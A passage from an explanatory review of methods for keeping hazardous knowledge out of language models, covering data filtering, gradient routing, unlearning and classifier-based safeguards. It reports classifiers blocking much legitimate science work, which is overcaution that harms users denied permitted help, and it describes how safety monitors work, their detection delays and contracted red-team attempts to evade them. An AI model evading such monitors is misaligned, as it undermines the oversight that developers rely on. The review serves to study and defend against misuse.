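Both filtered models score at chance on the cloze test, since pure guessing on 1,076 questions usually lands within about 2.6 points of 25%. On multiple choice, both score above chance. With the shortcut questions dropped, the unfiltered model is 18 points above chance and the weak-filter model is 9 points above, so the weak filter removed half of the margin and the strong filter removed slightly less.

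The remaining 9 or 10 points could also come from shortcuts. The set excluded only questions that all three models had guessed, so some guessable questions must have survived. The filtered models may also be able to recognise a plausible answer from the general biology they did learn, even though they couldn't produce it. The cloze test doesn't settle this because it is harder for every model, and even the unfiltered one scores only 11 points above chance. A cautious reading is that filtering removed at least half of the knowledge these questions measure, and perhaps nearly all of it.

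One failed experiment gives the shortcut explanation some support. EleutherAI had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then mixed the results into the last phase of training, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. But training on these documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. False text shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to exploit clues in the questions.

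The researchers also considered whether the filter had removed so many exam-like documents that the filtered models were simply bad at multiple choice. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, screened with the term list. Both models gained about 2 points on the hazardous questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

Filtering was no better at lowering knowledge scores than the best treatments applied after training. Circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did and cloze scores slightly less. Filtering's advantage was that it better withstood fine-tuning on hazardous papers, although filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

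### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Anthropic tried document filtering on a wider range of hazards. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one model in each pair on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, with the same number of training examples.

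They tested the models on WMDP questions. At a "medium" model size, which they don't specify further, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each figure plus or minus 0.4 points. That is a drop of only 2.9 points, yet they describe it as a 33% reduction, because they count from chance. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above. The share that survived is

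5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67,

which makes the reduction about a third.

Measuring the reduction from chance is reasonable, since guessing alone scores 25%. But the starting margin above chance is so small that small errors in accuracy change the result considerably. If each accuracy is off by up to 0.4 points, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. Two-thirds of the margin also remained after filtering, although some of that may come from test-taking tricks like those EleutherAI found in the same benchmark. The experiment is evidence that filtering reduces hazardous knowledge, but much weaker evidence that filtering can eliminate it.

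The study is more useful for choosing a classifier. Chen and colleagues compared six methods. The one that needed the least computation searched for listed names of dangerous substances and similar terms. A more elaborate method used a "canary" model trained on harmful text, and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. Two others classified documents according to a written description of harmful content. One used a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the other used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with the description in its prompt.

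They scored most of the classifiers with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The score reaches 1 only if the classifier makes no errors of either kind, and it is low if either quantity is low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, and the small model was second at 0.94.

Claude was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining set, so the small classifier scanned it first, and in one version of the filter Claude added a second step. Unexpectedly, the model trained on the output of this two-step filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. The small classifier worked better alone, and the 33% figure comes from that version.

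This is probably because the classifiers' test documents were artificial. Chen and colleagues had no labelled web pages, so they used Claude's answers to harmless science questions as harmless documents and its answers to WMDP questions as harmful ones. Web pages are messier than these answers. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a model may learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text better from labelled examples. An F1 score is only as informative as the test documents, and the only reliable way to evaluate a filter is to train a model on the data it lets through.

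### Filtering single tokens

Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents, but few documents are dangerous throughout. Rathi and Radford looked at how medical text is spread across FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and found that only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so a document filter would have discarded the other half unnecessarily. It would also have kept medical sentences in documents that were mostly about something else.

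A model can learn from stray sentences in its training data. Radford et al. (2019) trained GPT-2 on documents chosen to be in English, but a few of them quoted some French, and the model learned basic French.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a proxy domain because they couldn't afford to train models big enough to show dangerous capabilities. They wanted the models to forget medicine, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but retain other subjects, the closest of which was biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried two ways of filtering a token.

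Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but gives the model no training signal for predicting them. The loss is in effect

−Σ m_t log p(token t | preceding tokens),

where m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other.

Token removal goes further than masking by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder. Suppose that "the rash on his arm" is medical in the sentence "The farmer asked about the rash on his arm, and then he drove home". With masking, the model isn't trained to predict those words, but they remain in its context when it predicts "and then he drove home". With removal, the context contains placeholders instead. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may learn something about the medical words from using them as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

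### Labelling billions of tokens

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and nobody has a set of web pages with each medical word marked. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder. A language model's activations are hard to interpret because each number in them usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features match a recognisable idea, such as "references to health and medical information".

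They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, and proceeded as follows.

1. One Claude model wrote a short description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, at least four standard deviations above their average. Requiring two guards against features with poor or overly broad descriptions.
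3. A token next to a medical one also counted as medical if at least one medical feature was active on it at all. Repeating this step extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample of 128,000 documents. They then used tokens from this sample to train a classifier that needs much less compute. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one. The classifier combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, because whether a word such as "virus" refers to medicine or computing may depend on the words after it as well as those before.

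Training these small models on text rich in medical papers improved the labels. The final version, which Rathi and Radford describe as having 224 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, the kind of classifier used in *Deep Ignorance*, has 395 million parameters and reached 0.812 on the same task. When they filtered the same share of tokens with classifiers of different quality, the better classifiers made better filters. These results are consistent with Anthropic's disappointing one, because here the test pages came from the same collection as the training data.

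### Compute slowdown

Loss on medical text shows that filtering has an effect, but the size of a difference in loss is hard to interpret. Rathi and Radford convert it into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into pretraining. Suppose a filtered model took compute C_f to train and has a certain loss on medical text. Let C_b be the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

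S = C_f / C_b.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, an unfiltered model can match a document-filtered model's grasp of medical text with about one-thirtieth of the compute. It can match a token-filtered model's grasp with less than one seven-thousandth.

We can also express this as model size. Rathi and Radford gave each model an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of that number. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so on medical text their best filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, performs like an unfiltered model with about 22 million. For document filtering, the square root is about 5.5 and the equivalent model has about 330 million parameters.

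The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters and used roughly 890 times less compute than the largest. A slowdown of 7,000 is outside that range, so it appears to come from extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models and is better read as "thousands" than as a measurement.

The slowdown also depends on loss, which might overstate the method's effect because masking acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. The researchers therefore tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States, and the filtered models scored near chance on both. The models also gave free answers to common health questions. Claude judged the responses after token filtering to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, including one that described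 bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering affected the free answers less.

### Why the effect grew with scale

Filtering became more effective as the models got larger. A language model's loss usually falls with compute C along a power law, which for unfiltered and filtered models we can write as

L_b = A · C^(−a) and L_f = B · C^(−b).

The exponents a and b say how fast each kind of model improves. Rathi and Radford found that on medical text the exponent was smaller for filtered models, so b is less than a. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the slowdown gives

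S = k · C_f^(1 − b/a),

where k is a constant. Because b/a is less than 1, the slowdown rises with compute. For example, if b were half of a (an invented figure), S would grow with the square root of compute, and a hundredfold increase in training would make the slowdown ten times larger.

A likely reason for the smaller exponent is that larger models also train on more text. As an unfiltered model is scaled up, it sees more medical text and gets better at learning from it. A filtered model has only the medical tokens that the classifier missed and what it can infer from related subjects, so extra compute improves its medical knowledge less.

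Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, delaying it until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. This supports the claim that pretraining is the right stage to withhold a capability, and suggests that filtering only the last phase of training would achieve much less.

Rathi and Radford see a benefit of filtering for developers who also want an unfiltered version for vetted users. Since most of the effect comes from early filtering, a developer could affordably train the missing material back in at the end, while an attacker would still find this expensive. The protection this gives depends on the attacker, because anyone with the weights, the data and the computers would face a similar cost.

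### Filtering with poor labels

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels about 11% of the time, and for a less familiar hazard the labels could be much worse. To see how much this matters, Rathi and Radford took the output of their best classifier and flipped labels at random. With a classifier accuracy of 0.89 and a share r of labels flipped, the error rate is

1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r.

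Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even a small increase made filtering much less effective when the error rate was low, but further errors made less difference once it was high.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, the score above which the classifier discards a token. This raises recall, because fewer dangerous tokens stay in the training data, and usually reduces precision, because the classifier also discards more harmless tokens. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 tokens are medical. At a high threshold, the classifier discards 80 tokens, of which 72 are medical. Precision is 72/80, or 90%, and recall is 72%, so 28 medical tokens remain in the training data. At a low threshold, it discards 300 tokens, of which 98 are medical. Precision falls to about 33% and recall rises to 98%. Only two medical tokens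 remain, but the classifier also discards 202 of the 900 harmless tokens, or about 22%.

Discarding some harmless tokens to remove more of the dangerous ones can be worthwhile, because the remaining harmless tokens still cover the harmless subjects, while the few medical tokens that slip through cover very little medicine. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that discarded between 3% and 50% of all tokens. With enough compute, aggressive filtering brought models closer to the goal of knowing little medicine and much else. But it also made models of any given size worse at everything, so a developer with poor labels needs a bigger training run to compensate. *Deep Ignorance* also filters aggressively, using a low threshold and a broad term list.

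The labels also don't have to mark individual tokens. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens, although the filters built on them fell further behind as models grew. A large token classifier trained on the output of a weaker one outperformed it, while a document classifier trained the same way did worse. These results are encouraging for real hazards, because the features of an existing autoencoder may be too coarse to separate dangerous text from its surroundings.

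### What a medical proxy leaves open

Medicine is easier to filter out of training data than weapons knowledge because it is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary, plentiful text and ready-made exams. The dangerous part of virology is a small portion of the field and shares nearly all its vocabulary with vaccine research, so a classifier has to make much finer distinctions with far fewer examples. The experiments on medicine show that a model can lack most knowledge of a large subject and still be competent elsewhere, but they don't show that a developer can separate the dangerous part of a subject from the rest as precisely.

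The classifiers also detect text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model capable in it. Rathi and Radford concede that the classifiers may miss some influential tokens because they don't look medical. For weapons, the missed text might include ordinary chemistry or laboratory technique that no developer would want to remove.

The largest uncertainty is how well filtering works at scale. The upward trend in slowdown has been measured only up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the models in *Deep Ignorance*, though larger, were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. If a training set had 100,000 hazardous documents, a filter with 98% recall would leave 2,000 of them. That may be too few to teach a small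 model much, but nobody has shown that it is too few to teach a frontier model.

Labels may also become harder to get. Rathi and Radford relied on Gemma and Claude for labels, and both are far more capable than the models they were training. A company building the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, although a weaker one may be good enough if classifiers continue to outperform the models whose labels they learn from.

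Barez and colleagues worry that a model may reconstruct what it lacks from harmless knowledge. These experiments don't address that worry, because they measured what a model can recall, explain or predict. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model would have to reason at length about the dangerous task, which would give monitoring software much more text to check for signs of the attempt. That helps a company that runs its own model and can read the reasoning, but anyone running an open-weight model can choose not to monitor it.

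## The case for confining dangerous knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

A capable model may learn from the little dangerous text that a filter misses, so advocates of localisation would leave dangerous text in the training data and control where the model stores what it learns from it. The developer sets aside some parameters before pretraining, trains the model so that dangerous knowledge gathers in them, and deletes them at the end. Advocates mainly claim that this approach tolerates missing labels, because knowledge from unlabelled dangerous text tends to gather in the same parameters.

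### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing*. At each training step, a program works backwards through the network to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. Gradient routing applies a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest case, a 1 in the mask lets part of the update through and a 0 blocks it. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, so the mask affects only which weights that text changes.

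In one demonstration, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and forced updates for the word "California" through a single number in the activations of 13 layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers had not forced updates for those words through it, so labelling one word had localised a broader concept.

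They then tried removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added spare neurons, routed selected words from these stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage from the deletion. When some forget stories were unlabeled, this method raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. When all were labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

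A test on a 700-million-parameter model gave messier results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "influenza". Deleting the chosen region raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers. The loss increase was larger on the papers than on web text only after a short repair on web text, followed by retraining on two of the papers. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on the papers and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the 0.18 increase, so the effect extended beyond those tokens.

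Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption" and suggest that it happens in three steps. Labelled text first creates useful features in the designated region. When the model then trains on related text without a label, those features are already active and improve its predictions. This leaves less error to correct, so training is less likely to build the same features in the rest of the network. This explanation requires the designated region to take part in predicting unlabelled text. It doesn't do so in DEMix, an older modular design, which failed to remove the knowledge unless every story to be forgotten had a label.

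### Selective gradient masking step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed an improved version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It works as follows.

1. The developer divides the parameters into a forget part and a retain part. In the larger of their two main experiments, the forget part had one of the 32 attention heads in each layer (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 units in each MLP.
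2. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups: text it confidently labels as dangerous, text it confidently labels as harmless, and everything else, which counts as unlabelled.
3. On dangerous text, the model predicts with all its parameters, but the program sets the gradient for the retain part to zero. Only the forget part learns from this text.
4. On unlabelled text, the model trains normally and any parameter can change.
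5. On text labelled harmless, the program temporarily sets the forget part to zero, so that the model learns to work without it.
6. After training, the developer sets the forget part to zero permanently.

The update on dangerous text is therefore

∇θ = (∇θ_forget, 0),

where ∇θ_forget is the ordinary gradient for the forget part. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the signal at the activations instead. That also changes the gradients of earlier layers, which disrupts training, and it leaves some weights outside the forget part open to updates from dangerous text. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the weights change.

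### How much unlabelled knowledge escapes

To control the labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They then moved some Spanish stories into the unlabelled group by hiding their labels. Filtering became much less effective as soon as a few Spanish stories were unlabelled, while SGTM's effectiveness declined slowly.

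They measured the escape of knowledge as "leakage". With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model had trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any mask. After deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because every missed token trains the model in the ordinary way. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, larger models would need less accurate labels, whereas filtering may need more accurate ones.

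Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They gave a finished model Spanish and English text without masks and measured how strongly each text would change each part, relative to the size of that part's weights. Spanish mostly changed the forget part and English mostly changed the retain part, as expected if absorption occurs. But the retain part received updates of similar size from both languages. Their explanation is that an update's direction, which they did not measure, matters as well as its size. The leakage figures are therefore stronger evidence that absorption happens than these gradient measurements are of how it works.

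SGTM left the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. SGTM's advantage also disappears if the classifier catches all the Spanish, because filtering then removes all of it. Spanish is also an easy target, because it has many tokens that English stories don't contain.

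### Removing biology from Wikipedia

A harder test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues added no artificial errors here and relied on Wikipedia's own topic classifier. It gave each article only one category, so an article on medicine might contain a good deal of unlabelled biology.

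They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's final loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A high penalty is desirable only for biology, since that is the knowledge being removed.

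| Model | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties because the filtered models trained more on general articles in place of the discarded ones. A 95% penalty corresponds to a 20-fold compute slowdown, and a 99% penalty to a 100-fold slowdown. The 100-fold figure involves some extrapolation, since the largest model behind the conversion used only about 56 times as much compute as the smallest.

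SGTM clearly beat the strict filter on both biology and related subjects. Compared with the weak filter, it removed more biology but also lost much more medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still offers the better trade-off, because at points in training where the models were equally good at the retained subjects, the SGTM model was always worse at biology. This rules out the possibility that SGTM simply produced a weaker model overall. A developer choosing between finished models might still prefer the weak filter if keeping medical knowledge mattered more than removing the remaining biology.

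The higher biology loss came from many tokens becoming moderately harder to predict, rather than from a few very large errors. The model withstood further training about as well as the strictly filtered one. The experiments measured knowledge only by loss and did not test a dangerous capability, because models this small can't produce meaningful scores on WMDP. Shilov and colleagues caution that real hazardous text probably makes up much less than 4% of a training set, and that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger and often have a different architecture.

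### Several models from one training run

With localisation, one training run yields both a full model for vetted users and a restricted one for the public. Training the two separately would take about twice as much compute.

In practice, training choices that improve one version can harm the other. Under the settings that removed biology best, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, probably because labelled biology could change only a very small part of the network. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the forget part and also let biology text update some shared weights. The penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, to 88%, so the public version knew more biology than either filtered model.

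Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed a successor for this purpose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small extra MLP for each restricted subject to every layer. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i E_i(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E_core is the main MLP, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and in the main experiments it updated the shared weights about half the time. Letting more of these updates through improved the shared weights but also made removal less complete.

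One 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject supplied 0.25% of the training tokens, a more realistic share than biology had in the Wikipedia data. With different modules switched on or off, the model approximated five separately filtered models using a fifth of the training compute. It also worked with all the modules on at once, although it had never trained that way.

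GRAM removed more than filtering did in a 400-million-parameter model when half the labels were missing. An ordinary model could match GRAM's loss on the removed subjects with 60% of its training, and the filtered model's with 85%. GRAM's advantage is considerable, but 60% is a slowdown of only about 1.7 times. Loss also counts ordinary language, so the figure does not mean that 60% of the virology remained. SGTM's figures came from a different conversion between loss and compute, so they are not directly comparable.

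Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they pretrained a model without the restricted subjects, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each subject. With complete labels this worked about as well as GRAM, so a developer with excellent labels can get several versions of a model without routing any gradients. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several subjects were switched on together. The case for localisation over filtering therefore depends heavily on absorption, and Roland and colleagues have not directly verified that absorption explains their result.

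GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more dangerous capability as models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. Nobody knows whether the separation lasts through the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, describes it as early research and says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model.

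### Looking for the right parameters afterwards

Localisation has to begin before the model learns the dangerous material, so it cannot be used on a model that has already learned it. A developer could instead try to find the relevant parameters in such a model and edit only those, but it is hard to check that they are the right ones because normally nobody knows where a model has stored a fact.

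In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by adding the facts to the models themselves. They continued pretraining open-weight models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on text that included invented people's email addresses, birthplaces, phone numbers and driving licences. They split the people into six groups and used gradient masks so that training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested unlearning methods on removing three groups' details while keeping those of the other three.

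The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen weight holding the unwanted facts shows more sign of deliberate editing than one elsewhere. Perfect targeting scores 1 and indiscriminate editing scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, a variant of negative preference optimisation called SimNPO, scored 0.515. SimNPO almost stopped the model from giving out the addresses, but it targeted the right weights barely better than chance. Two methods that try to locate knowledge before editing it did no better.

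For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient method the locations of the weights to edit, so its score of 0.915 is unsurprising. But it also removed the addresses slightly better than SimNPO, and the researchers recovered the fewest addresses after using it. Precision did not consistently make removal more lasting, since SimNPO resisted recovery equally well for phone and licence numbers. The planted facts are also unusual because they are stored in randomly scattered weights, and a model may not store naturally learned knowledge in any one place. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers training on sensitive data may do better to confine it from the start.

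### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Another option for an existing model is to abandon its weights and keep only its behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first unlearn the dangerous knowledge and then train a new model, the student, to imitate the result. For each token, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, by minimising

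KL = Σ p_teacher(x) log [p_teacher(x) / p_student(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens x. The value is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

New weights matter because a model's old weights can retain knowledge that its outputs no longer show. Lee and colleagues trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages until their outputs almost matched. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, the same way. When all three then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate.

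This is probably because a new student learns only from the teacher's outputs and can't pick up Korean that never affects them. The old weights, by contrast, already encode Korean, and imitation training only has to change them enough to keep it out of the outputs. A student will also copy any unwanted skill that still affects the teacher's outputs, so distillation can't repair poor unlearning. In an arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with more of the unwanted skill and less of the wanted skill than a rival method did, and the RMU teacher's student was easier to retrain.

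Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them by imitation. The student's starting weights are

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. If α is 0, nothing changes; if α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. A larger α made the removed ability harder to restore but lengthened the repair.

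At the strongest settings, the student resisted retraining as well as a perfectly filtered model while using 60 to 80% of the compute needed to pretrain that model. Including the original pretraining, a developer would therefore use 1.6 to 1.8 times the compute of one pretraining run. The advantage over filtering is that unlearning needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, and for them unlearning the teacher first would add little compute.

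The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and no noise. When the model was retrained, its WMDP scores recovered more slowly than they did after unlearning alone, but MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

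## The case for leaving the capability in place and refusing its misuse

Unlearning, filtering and localisation all aim to produce a public model that lacks the dangerous capability. In the fourth approach, the developer instead lets the model learn whatever it can, trains it to refuse harmful requests, and adds checks on what users ask and who they are. This suppresses the capability rather than removing it, which supporters consider an advantage because the knowledge stays available for legitimate work.

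### Why keep dangerous knowledge

Many people need the capability for legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise in defending crops. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to make plants resistant to a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams, and expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

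Six teams are a small sample, and the time saved is only an estimate. But Anthropic counted this exercise as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model was approaching the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Protecting the crop would take largely the same skill that raised this concern, so a developer who removed that skill to prevent misuse would probably lose much of the benefit too.

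Whether a fact is dangerous also depends on who has it. Barez and colleagues give the example of detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals need and attackers can exploit. Removing it from the weights denies it to both, whereas a check when a request is made can take the user and the purpose into account.

A model may assemble some dangerous abilities from harmless parts, such as basic programming concepts, which leaves a developer with nothing obvious to remove. Barez and colleagues consider these abilities the hardest to remove, harder even than knowledge whose safety depends on context. A developer can still watch for misuse of the combined ability, even if removing its parts would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

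Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. A model that does not understand security vulnerabilities in detail might fail to recognise one, or might write one into a customer's software. Barez and colleagues conclude that good safeguards may require keeping some of the knowledge that developers want to remove. They also warn that a model that no longer knows one route to a dangerous chemical might suggest another that is harder to detect.

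These are mostly arguments rather than experimental results, and Barez and colleagues still see a role for unlearning as one safeguard among several. The argument that a model needs dangerous knowledge to recognize misuse is also weaker when a separate program screens requests. A developer could give the knowledge only to that program and leave it out of the public model, although this wouldn't help the public model write secure code.

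### Three layers and what they leave in the weights

The first layer is refusal training, which changes the weights but leaves most of the knowledge in them. Anthropic often tests for dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks this training. It did not directly compare the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with the final version, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

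Refusal training misses some requests, which is why developers want a second layer of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in tests with harmful prompts in seven languages, the model's answers were harmless 96.3% of the time without added instructions or classifiers. About one harmful prompt in 27 therefore got some help. The prompts covered 16 policy areas, including drugs and eating disorders, so the result doesn't measure the failure rate for weapons requests alone.

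That layer consists of classifiers, separate programs that monitor the conversation. For cybersecurity, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks from automated testers, emphasizing long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

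Barez and colleagues point out that a classifier leaves the main model's knowledge unchanged. This makes the classifier easy to revise. Within two days of publishing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic had changed how one of the model's safeguards responds.

Verified access, the third layer, lifts some of the classifiers' blocks for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Security researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for permission to use Opus 5 to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and companies can apply to use it for penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's consent. This layer also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

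### One model released as two

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of this approach because they have the same weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with additional classifiers. It lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software, and planned to give vetted biologists access to it for specific beneficial projects. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar division for unlearning, but in their proposal the public would use a separate, altered model.

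Fable 5's new classifiers detect requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, or work on building frontier language models. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Flagged requests from software that calls the model directly are blocked by default, though developers can choose to have the weaker model answer.

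Handing a request to a weaker model, rather than refusing it, still gives the user an answer but withholds the stronger model's additional ability. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. For requests that the classifiers catch, the public is therefore about as well protected as it would be with a less capable model, without anyone having to find the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

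Falling back to Opus 4.8 for flagged requests has a small drawback, because Opus 4.8 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse. In Anthropic's tests, the whole system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures of behaviour. Anthropic still considers the system safer, since a less capable model may do less harm even if it cooperates more often.

Refusing misuse depends on detecting the harmful requests. In one test, a model had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), but the flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so some of the work was usually complete by then. Those early turns may have been harmless preparation, but a classifier that relies on a pattern of activity can't stop the first steps in that pattern.

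Deliberate attempts to evade the classifiers are a harder test. Anthropic hired three outside groups to attack Opus 5's cyber safeguards. One completed a single task after about 100 hours, using a technique that Anthropic doubts would transfer to other tasks. The other two completed none, although one spent only about 16 hours on manual attacks. Anthropic describes Fable 5's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible to break. Time-limited contracted tests support the claim of extreme difficulty for now, but they can't show how well the safeguards will withstand attackers who keep trying for several years.

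### The cost to ordinary users

The rice-blast researcher benefits from a capable model only if the classifiers don't block the work. Anthropic admits that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. It also designed the cyber classifiers to block dual-use activities, so they were certain to block some legitimate requests.

The best public measure of this cost comes from FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult computing tasks with an emphasis on science and engineering, such as computational biology and physics simulation. When Anthropic ran the benchmark itself, the classifiers behaved very differently on its two models:

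| Model | Calls flagged | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% |

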